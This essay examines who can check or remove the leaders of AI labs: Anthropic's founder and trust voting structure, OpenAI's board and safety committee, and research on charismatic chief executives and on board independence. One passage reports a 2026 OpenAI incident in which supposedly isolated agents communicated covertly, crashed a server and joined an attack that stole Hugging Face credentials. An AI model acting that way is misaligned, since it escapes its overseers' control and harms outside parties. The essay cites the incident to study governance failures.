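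In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that Anthropic's staff could at any time change Claude's constitution, the document of principles the company uses to train its models. Amodei agreed that the company revises it internally, and added that outsiders can compare different labs' constitutions and that Anthropic once polled the public about what to include. He raised the idea of giving elected governments a say, but said he would not do it today because legislatures are too slow. Under the process he described, outsiders can comment on changes but cannot veto them.

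Labs can also use their discretion to be more careful. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted to improve security and the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

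Anthropic's delay of its next model is evidence of restraint, especially because the company had seemed to rule it out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took its October prospectus to mean that it would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did. The reversal also shows how much depends on what Anthropic's leaders currently think. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will decide for itself in January whether to extend the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that Anthropic had not just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay were fake. If an outside inspector could confirm the delay, the public would not need to rely on Amodei's word or on a whistleblower.

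### Where staff learn the strategy

Every two weeks Amodei speaks to all of Anthropic for about an hour. He works through a three- or four-page document on the company's models, its competitors and world politics, then takes questions. Staff call the talk a Dario Vision Quest, a name he says he tried to resist. He also writes frankly in his own Slack channel, often in reply to worries staff raised in surveys. He told Patel that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture.

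Amodei has a sensible reason for doing this. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the time, and he thinks a message loses something when it passes down through six levels of management. Employees can also argue with him on Slack, according to someone close to him quoted by The Information, who says he responds "in good faith as a peer". Many chief executives of large companies are much harder to reach.

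The same habits can make staff depend on Amodei. If employees hear about the strategy, the competition and the state of the world mainly from one persuasive person, they will find it harder to notice when he is wrong. Amodei told Patel that he wants everyone "on the same page about the mission" and debating how to achieve it. That leaves room to argue about methods, but perhaps less room to question whether Anthropic should be building these models at all. His talks also do more to spread his views among staff than to bring bad news to him. An employee could check whether anyone else presents an opposing case at these meetings, whether staff can ask questions anonymously, and whether an argument on Slack has ever changed a decision.

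Karen Hao, who interviewed more than 260 people for *Empire of AI*, told Big Think that Altman cultivates alignment among OpenAI employees through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". She followed some employees for years and saw their beliefs change dramatically after they joined. She blames echo chambers in which talented, respected colleagues all talk the same way. Executives also tell staff to expect criticism when they attempt something ambitious, which makes it easy to dismiss outside criticism.

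Hao is a severe critic of OpenAI, and people who grew more convinced of AI's power may have been responding reasonably to the evidence, since the models they worked on improved very quickly. A shared purpose can also turn people against a leader. In Hao's account, both sides of the 2023 dispute over Altman accepted OpenAI's founding goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Outsiders can learn more by asking employees for the best argument against their lab's strategy than by asking whether they believe in its mission. Employees who cannot give one may never have heard one at work.

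### If the leader left tomorrow

Anthropic's daily operations look fairly well prepared for Amodei's absence. His sister Daniela, the company's president, runs them. He mostly stays out of decisions about pay and reorganizations, and has left much of the dealing with Musk and the Trump administration to others.

Strategy seems to depend more on Amodei. Senior executives compare him to a lighthouse because whatever he turns his attention to gets a lot of focus. He told Patel he worries that someone will come into his office with half a page of notes and give him two minutes to choose between two options, and that his hurried answer will turn out to be "the most consequential thing ever". That worry makes sense only if such decisions reach him without much review by anyone else.

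Nolan notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. This is weak evidence that the company relies on trust in him, since companies routinely warn investors about losing key executives. An employee could check which decisions waited the last time the leader was ill or travelling, and whether anyone made an unpopular decision that still stood when the leader came back.

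Most of xAI's co-founders have left, and the company carried on without them, so they were evidently replaceable. Their departures don't show whether it could carry on without Musk, who is still there.

### What research on charismatic chief executives has found

Researchers have found little evidence that charismatic chief executives run more successful companies. Henry Tosi and colleagues (2004) studied 59 large American companies and asked senior managers how much confidence and optimism the chief executive inspired. The University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002) reports early results showing that charisma was unrelated to company performance except in volatile markets, where it helped. More charismatic chief executives received higher pay.

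*Does CEO charisma matter?* (Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2006) used a larger sample of 770 surveys from top managers who worked with 128 chief executives of major American companies. It compared the managers' ratings of charisma with company performance before and after. Chief executives got higher ratings after their companies had done well, but higher ratings did not predict better performance afterwards, even in uncertain conditions. This casts doubt on the exception Tosi's team had found. The result is more convincing because one co-author, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, had defended charismatic chief executives in a newspaper column called "Three Cheers for Charisma", which the blog post *Charismatic Leaders* (2002) describes.

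This fits Weber's point that followers treat success as proof of a leader's gifts. Investors may be especially easy to impress. Research summarized in the University of Florida's *UF Research* (2003) found that securities analysts tended to overestimate the future earnings of companies with charismatic chief executives.

In *When Does Charisma Matter for Top-Level Leaders?* (2015), Philippe Jacquart and John Antonakis analysed the 24 US presidential elections from 1916 to 2008, measuring charisma by the rhetorical techniques in candidates' speeches. Charisma made more difference when the economic evidence about the incumbent party's performance was mixed. An experiment with fictional chief executives gave a similar result. AI labs can show that their models sell, but outsiders can't easily tell how well the labs manage the danger of a catastrophe, so a gifted speaker may have a large advantage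 on that subject.

Too much charisma may also make leaders less effective. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Leader Charisma*, Jasmine Vergauwe and colleagues (2018) measured charisma with a personality questionnaire. In one study, coworkers rated the effectiveness of 306 business leaders, and leaders with slightly above-average charisma were rated highest. The most charismatic tended to be strong on strategy and weak on day-to-day operations. Anthropic's division of work between the two Amodeis might help with that weakness.

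These studies have limits for judging AI labs because few of the leaders had founded a company to change the world, and none of the researchers measured harm to outsiders.

### The case for visionary founders

Founders sometimes see something important before anyone can prove it. In 2019 OpenAI described the reading comprehension of its language model GPT-2 as "rudimentary". Amodei, who then worked there, was alarmed because he thought such models would keep improving with more data and computing power. He later said he hadn't known if he was "crazy or prescient". The models did keep improving, and a committee that waited for proof would have started years late.

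A trusted founder can also persuade people to accept sacrifices. Anthropic refused to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. An ordinary chief executive might have been unable to keep refusing. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, told The Information that investors have "tremendous power" over a lab that constantly needs money for chips. If staff would leave with the founder, the founder has some power to resist investors.

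This also makes checks on the founder risky. If directors weaken a founder who cares about safety, a manager who cares mainly about the share price may benefit. Written rules offer limited protection, because nobody can anticipate every danger from a technology that changes every few months. Someone who understands the purpose of a rule can adapt when its wording no longer fits. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

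The argument gives good reasons to protect a founder from shareholders, but much weaker reasons to exempt the founder from questions by people who share the mission and have no money at stake. Even principled leaders make compromises. For example, Anthropic took investment from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI should help democracies weaken autocracies. He told staff that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He may be right, but someone else should be able to judge when such a compromise goes too far.

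### How a lab differs from a spiritual group

Lab staff are in a far stronger position than Sogyal's attendants or the members of the Legion of Christ, because they don't live under their leader's roof or confess their doubts to him. Some even make fun of him, which is hard to imagine in Sogyal's inner circle. Anthropic employees have joked that Amodei's preoccupation with Altman amounts to "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's Twitter handle.

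Researchers' freedom to join a rival lab probably reduces the risk most. A researcher who leaves a lab can often find similar work nearby, an option Sogyal's students did not have. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. But rival labs share many assumptions, including the belief that someone will build very powerful AI soon, so researchers who move between them only partly escape a common way of thinking.

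Journalists also watch the labs closely. When Amodei told staff on Slack that his dispute with the Pentagon was partly about refusing to give Trump "dictator-style" praise, The Information soon published it. Press attention works best when a reporter can understand the problem from a leaked message or a former employee's story, and it helps less when the danger lies in a technical test result that only a few people have seen.

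High pay can give employees enough savings to resign on principle, but it may also make them hesitate to give up a salary that few employers outside AI would match.

Unsold equity could give staff a serious reason to stay silent, one that members of the spiritual groups did not have. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, and after a stock market listing they often have to wait months longer. Until then, much of their wealth may depend on what investors think of the company. At Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, that depends partly on Amodei's reputation, so an employee who damaged it could also damage their own savings and their friends'. This pressure exists even without threats, and it is worse when the company can take shares away, as OpenAI's exit agreements once allowed. An assessor should find out how much of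 a typical employee's wealth is in unsold shares, when they can sell, and whether anyone at the company can stop them.

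## Working out who can legally overrule or remove the leader

A company's legal documents show who could remove its leader, however much staff and investors admire that person. The two most useful are the charter, which sets out what each class of shares can vote on, and the prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Both are long, but a reader only needs to find out who appoints the directors, who can remove them, who can dismiss the chief executive, and who can change those rules.

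The reader can then work out the smallest group of people who could remove the leader. Counting people is more useful than counting percentages, because a few people may decide how a large block of shares votes. Suppose a foundation with nine trustees holds 60 percent of a company's votes. Any five trustees can choose the whole board, and the other shareholders cannot outvote them. But if the founder can replace the trustees at will, nobody can remove the founder without the founder's consent.

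This method covers only legal power, which was not enough for OpenAI's directors in 2023. But people without the legal power to remove a leader have to rely on persuasion or a court, so it makes sense to start with the documents.

### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its draft prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither the Class F nor the Class T share carries any right to profits. Zinner's *Anthropic After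 the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote fills the other three.

The founders therefore cannot choose most of the board, although some headlines about the flotation implied that they control the company. They can choose the other three directors and defeat any general resolution they dislike. The Class A shares together never have more than 49.9 percent of the votes, even if more of them are sold to the public.

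Dario Amodei cannot use the founders' share alone. He and six others decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of the seven are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The other six are Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began and is often called a co-founder, but he has no say over the share because he does not belong to the company that holds it.

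The founders may also disagree or leave. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of them can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a resolution, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60 percent of Class A votes favour it, the founders' votes are split 60 to 40 in favour and the resolution passes. When the founders are split, the Class A shareholders, who include the founders themselves, therefore decide the outcome.

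The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. Until then, departures can reduce the number of votes needed to direct the share, from three with five founders to two with three. Two people could therefore direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, unless successors replace those who leave. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders can name ranked successors, but the names are confidential.

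The trust's share has no expiry date. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. At the time of the flotation, one of the five places was vacant, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

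Anthropic's founders helped select the original trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier observes that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees have since chosen their own colleagues, which should weaken the founders' influence over time, though people tend to choose like-minded colleagues.

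A board can normally dismiss a chief executive by a simple majority, which at Anthropic means four directors. The trust's four directors could therefore remove Amodei against the founders' wishes. If they refused, the trustees could replace them. With four trustees in office, three votes would be needed, assuming they decide by majority as they do when choosing new trustees. So three trustees, who own no part of Anthropic, may be the smallest group that could bring about Amodei's removal.

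That majority is less secure than it looks. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists the directors as of April 2026. The trust's four were Dario's sister Daniela, Reed Hastings of Netflix, Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan. If both Amodeis opposed Dario's removal, four of the other five directors on that list would have to support it, including at least one in a seat that the founders' share now controls. The trustees could avoid this problem by replacing Daniela first. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. Anyone relying on the trust should find out who gives that approval, because the trust would lose its majority without that seat.

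The trustees can do little beyond changing the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, leaving them to choose directors and give advice. Stokel-Walker adds that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. A trustee who objected to a release would apparently have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be out before either happened.

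Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need their staff's support to override the trust, but nobody else's. That requirement would be a strong safeguard if employees were ready to oppose the founders, but a weak one if they trusted Amodei's judgement more than that of four trustees most of them had never met.

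### OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a shorter chain of control. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns only 26 percent of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so a majority of them is the smallest group that could remove Altman. Fried and Reiter also write that investors holding two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the commercial company's directors in a 12-month period. The Foundation would still appoint their replacements.

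This arrangement is weak because largely the same people sit on both boards. When Fried and Reiter wrote their paper, every director of the commercial company was also a Foundation director. If those directors failed to act against Altman on the company's board, they would have to overrule themselves on the Foundation's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. They can bring a different view, but they don't make up a majority of the Foundation's board.

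Elon Musk has about 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. If SpaceX's directors dismissed him, he could vote them out and have a new board reappoint him. A charter clause protecting his job would matter mainly if he lost his majority. Mark Zuckerberg's majority protects him in the same way at Meta, where his special shares carry ten votes each.

Demis Hassabis has far less legal protection at Google DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns the lab, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can dismiss Hassabis as he could any other senior manager. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Hassabis may be as widely admired as the other leaders, but he needs the support of people who have their own reasons for wanting DeepMind to succeed commercially.

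| Lab and leader | Who chooses most directors | Who can change the rules | Smallest group that could remove the leader against his will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Probably three trustees, if they first replace any reluctant directors |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | Mainly the Foundation, under the eye of two state attorneys general | A majority of the Foundation's directors |
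| xAI (SpaceX), Elon Musk | Musk | Mainly Musk | Nobody, while he keeps his majority |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Mainly Zuckerberg | Nobody, while he keeps his majority |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Page and Brin, at Alphabet | Mainly Page and Brin, at Alphabet | One person, Alphabet's chief executive |

A small number in the last column does not necessarily mean strong accountability. Pichai can remove Hassabis, but he might do so because DeepMind was being too careful. An assessor should also ask what the people in that column want and what they are likely to know.

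### The case for founder control

The founders' main argument is that investors may push Anthropic to abandon its mission. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said that giving the founders extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic explains in its prospectus, which Wise quotes, that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company asked its existing shareholders to approve these new voting rights before the flotation, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

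If a lab gave up revenue for its mission, shareholders who invested for profit could elect directors who promise never to let that happen again. At Anthropic they could win at most three of the seven board seats, but three hostile directors could still make it hard for the other four to run the company.

The founders' share also lets them give away their wealth without giving up control. Each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Doing so would ordinarily cause a founder to lose most of their votes. Lichtenberg explains that under the new arrangement, founders can keep a say over the controlling share even after giving away 98 percent of their equity. They would then have less to gain from putting profit ahead of safety.

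Anthropic has also kept votes away from the investors with the most obvious commercial interests. Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the company, and Google, with 13.4 percent, hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. So do the other companies that bought into a $26 billion private sale alongside the flotation, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom. But several of these investors also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner stresses that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, founders with 50.1 percent of the votes could not use those votes to make a supplier deliver.

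Anthropic could have kept investors out without giving these votes to the founders. The trust already had the right to elect four of the seven directors, and Anthropic could have let the trust or the employees fill the remaining seats. Because the founders hold these votes, they will be hard to remove even if the people who share their mission lose confidence in them. Anthropic warns public shareholders in its prospectus that they generally cannot affect a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

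### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of mission directors

Some legal scholars worry less about the founders than about the people meant to protect the mission. Fried and Reiter use the word "guardians" for mission directors, whose job is to protect a company's public purpose and who do not answer to ordinary investors, and for trustees who appoint those directors. They call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody outside the guardians' own circle can replace them.

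Investors can see whether a company made money and replace directors who ran it badly. There is no comparable measure of whether a company has benefited humanity, so nobody can write a contract that rewards mission directors for doing it. Most critics conclude that such directors will do too little, because the company needs money and its founders and staff don't want their shares to fall. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that mission directors may also do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own cause.

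Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave it with its own board. Independent directors controlled that board, chose their own successors, and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

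In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted the brand, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, an outcome the directors had helped to bring about by trying to end those sales.

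Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. The directors nearly destroyed the company's value for investors, and after Altman's return some of its most safety-minded researchers left for ventures that could compete with it. This interpretation assumes the directors acted at least partly to protect OpenAI's mission, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If the review was right, OpenAI is a poor example of directors pursuing a mission too zealously and a better one of directors who no longer trusted a chief executive but could not make his removal last.

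Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with this sharp conflict between mission directors and investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three is too few to estimate how often the arrangement fails, and at Ben & Jerry's it worked tolerably for twenty years before failing. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He and Reiter say they don't know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's mission directors had less power.

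Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over the brand's values, but Unilever controlled the business and could arrange the sale in Israel without them. A lab could repeat this mistake by giving its mission directors the right to object to a model while managers control the computers it runs on and the decision to release it. Those directors could cause a public crisis without stopping the release.

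### Whether investors can still override Anthropic's trust

Fried and Reiter suggest one reason Anthropic had avoided such a crisis. Before the flotation, a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and so presumably remove them. They call this power a "kill switch". Anthropic did not publish how large the majority had to be, though its legal advisers wrote that it would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

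Fried and Reiter think the threat of removal would mainly restrain unreasonable trustees. They argue that if humanity really were in danger, shareholders would be unlikely to oppose the trust, or would hold back for fear of public criticism. That may be too optimistic about AI. Experts disagree about how dangerous the next model is, so investors could sincerely believe the trustees were panicking when the trustees were right. An earlier online post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little.

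The trust can still be overruled after the flotation, but outside investors seem to have lost control of that power. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees now hold it if they act together. Outside investors could not win a general shareholder vote against a united group of founders, and several of the largest have no general vote at all. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties would have to agree. Neither account gives the exact majority required, so trustees and investors should check the charter's amendment rules before they rely on the trust or on their power to overrule it.

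If Mowshowitz is right, the change matters more for accountability than the founders' 50.1 percent does. The old override let investors restrain the trustees, who could restrain Amodei. Under the new one, the trustees can still remove him, but he, his co-founders and their employees can overrule the trustees. He would need at least three other founders and enough of the staff to agree. A popular founder facing dismissal is likely to have that support for at least a few days, which was long enough to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal at OpenAI in 2023.

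### What the returns on multi-class shares show

A company with multi-class shares gives some shares far more votes than others, usually to keep its founders in control. Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American initial public offerings in 2025 involved more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of the 31 offerings in 2025 did.

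Ritter found that multi-class technology companies that have gone public since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points on average over their first three years. Those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points.

This does not prove that founder control caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can bargain hardest for extra votes, so those companies might have done just as well with ordinary shares. A few enormous successes can also raise the average a lot. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar companies whose share structures differ for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and such cases are rare.

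Three years is also a short time in the life of a company. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that multi-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that this premium disappears roughly six to nine years after they go public. A founder's vision may be worth most when a company is young and few others understand what it is trying to do. Later the founder may be out of date, or wrong about something important, and still have the votes. Anthropic's founders' share has no fixed end date, so it could last for decades if three of the seven stay.

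None of these figures measures safety. A lab that halved its testing time might release models sooner and earn more, and its share price would rise unless investors expected an accident that cost the company money. Past returns also come from a period without the catastrophe that AI labs say they are trying to prevent. A founder who used voting control to delay a dangerous model could even produce lower returns than one who released it. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. That price reflects what investors expected the company to earn and doesn't show whether seven founders and four trustees can be trusted with the technology.

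## Giving the board independence and its own information

Directors can have the legal power to remove a founder and still never use it. The founder usually recruited them, and they usually joined because they already admired the founder. Most have other jobs and give the company a few days a year. They may know a great deal about finance or government but little about training AI models, and nearly everything they read about the company comes from the managers they are supposed to supervise.

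### Two boards that did not supervise

Theranos, a company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Its directors at various times included two former US secretaries of state, a former secretary of defense, two former senators and James Mattis, a retired general. Few of them knew much about laboratory testing. Mattis testified at Holmes's fraud trial in 2021 that he had not known Theranos was using other companies' machines for patients' tests. A director who understood blood testing might have asked which machine had produced a particular result.

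Better questions might not have been enough, because Holmes held most of the votes. She gave up that control only in 2018, to settle fraud charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting them. Until then, a worried director could resign or warn a regulator, but could not outvote her.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX barely had a board. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune, and professional investors put in more than $1 billion without insisting on directors who could supervise him. John Ray, who took over when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, told the court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Ray had handled the liquidation of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and wrote that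 he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

Juries convicted both founders of fraud. Even a good board might have failed to catch founders who were lying to it, so these cases are weak evidence of how much a better board would have achieved.

### Choosing the directors

Nominations matter most, because a founder who picks the candidates can fill the board with people who won't use the board's other powers. The best evidence comes from a change that companies didn't choose. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to let independent directors handle nominations. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2015), by Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis, compared companies that had to change with companies that already complied. The link between poor performance and the dismissal of the chief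 executive became stronger at companies that had to make their boards more independent, and at those that had to take insiders off the nominating committee.

The result is fairly convincing because the exchanges imposed the change. If companies had chosen it, well-run ones might have been more likely both to have independent boards and to dismiss bad managers. But the exchanges exempt companies where one person or group holds most of the votes for directors, so the finding has little bearing on Meta or SpaceX. Independence may also do less at a lab with a revered founder than the finding suggests, since Hamdani and Kastiel argue that directors with no ties to such a person can be just as deferential as those with ties.

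If the founder is kept out of nominations, directors who choose their own successors can become insular. They may also pick someone who doesn't understand the technology or someone the founder refuses to work with. A reasonable compromise is to let the founder comment on a shortlist but not add or remove names.

The board must then decide which ties disqualify a candidate. At OpenAI, Sam Altman is the only director who is also a manager, so by a narrow definition all the others are independent. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that a majority of them are entangled with its business. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Another group of critics, which publishes the website *OpenAI Report Card*, points to Adam D'Angelo's personal stake in the chip company Cerebras,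 with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after its restructuring. A director with money in a chip supplier may find it harder to vote for a long pause in training, though none of these ties proves that any director acted improperly.

Strict rules about directors' ties would exclude many of the people best able to judge a safety test. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, worked at OpenAI until 2021. METR, the nonprofit whose reviews of Anthropic appear below, began as a project inside a research centre he founded. A lab could sensibly bar anyone with a current financial interest in its success and accept former employees after several years away, though it would still end up with directors who know one another.

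### Giving directors their own information

Directors also need to meet regularly without the founder. The New York Stock Exchange requires non-management directors to hold such sessions. They work best as a fixed item at every meeting, because everyone will assume something is wrong if the board calls a special session to discuss the founder. The board should also use them to question the head of safety testing alone. The drawback is that the founder isn't there to correct mistakes or respond to a manager with a grievance. Directors can reduce that risk by putting any serious complaint to the founder before acting on it, unless doing so would expose the person who made it.

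Part-time directors cannot check a technical claim by themselves, so they need staff who answer to the board, a law firm that does not also work for management, and a budget that the finance department cannot cut. Money is a minor obstacle for a company that spends billions on chips. The larger problem is that board staff will ask engineers for explanations in the busiest weeks before a launch, and may start to behave like a second management team. They may also grow close to the people they are checking.

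Access to safety records is harder to arrange. A director who can open the incident log and the raw test results doesn't depend on someone else's choice of what goes into a briefing. But wider access makes leaks more likely, and engineers may write less frankly if they expect directors to read their notes. The records may also be too long to be useful without staff to sort through them.

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much a briefing can miss. During training and testing, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, gives the sequence:

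- The agents were communicating by 12 May. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole some of its internal credentials. OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible.

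Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its directors heard about the early signs. Honest weekly briefings from managers might not have helped, because the managers did not yet understand what they were seeing. Direct access to the records might not have helped either, since engineers who had those records misjudged them. A rule requiring staff to tell the board within a day whenever a model gets onto the internet without permission would have had a better chance, because nobody would first have to recognize the event as important.

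### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has the most developed arrangement for safety oversight by directors. The Safety and Security Committee it set up in May 2024 could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024), the committee also gained the authority to delay launches. When OpenAI announced the change, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

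The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release, under commitments that two state attorneys general obtained in 2025. Kolter stressed in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that this power covers everyday dangers, such as a chatbot that damages people's mental health, as well as catastrophes.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back. This record is better evidence than a written power nobody has tried to use, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee,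 or that it never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

Day-to-day decisions still rest with Altman. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company assesses its models' most dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

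It matters a great deal whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. If approval is required, a hesitant committee can stop a launch by asking for another week. Otherwise, the launch proceeds while the committee hesitates. The 2025 commitments refer to a contractual approval right over the company's safety and security actions, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the wording or explained what counts as such an action.

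The committee also seems short of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee's role. Still, a committee without its own staff has to rely on the company for information.

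Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This overlap should matter less on safety questions, where the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. In practice, though, directors who have just discussed next year's revenue have to put it out of their minds when they consider the committee's request.

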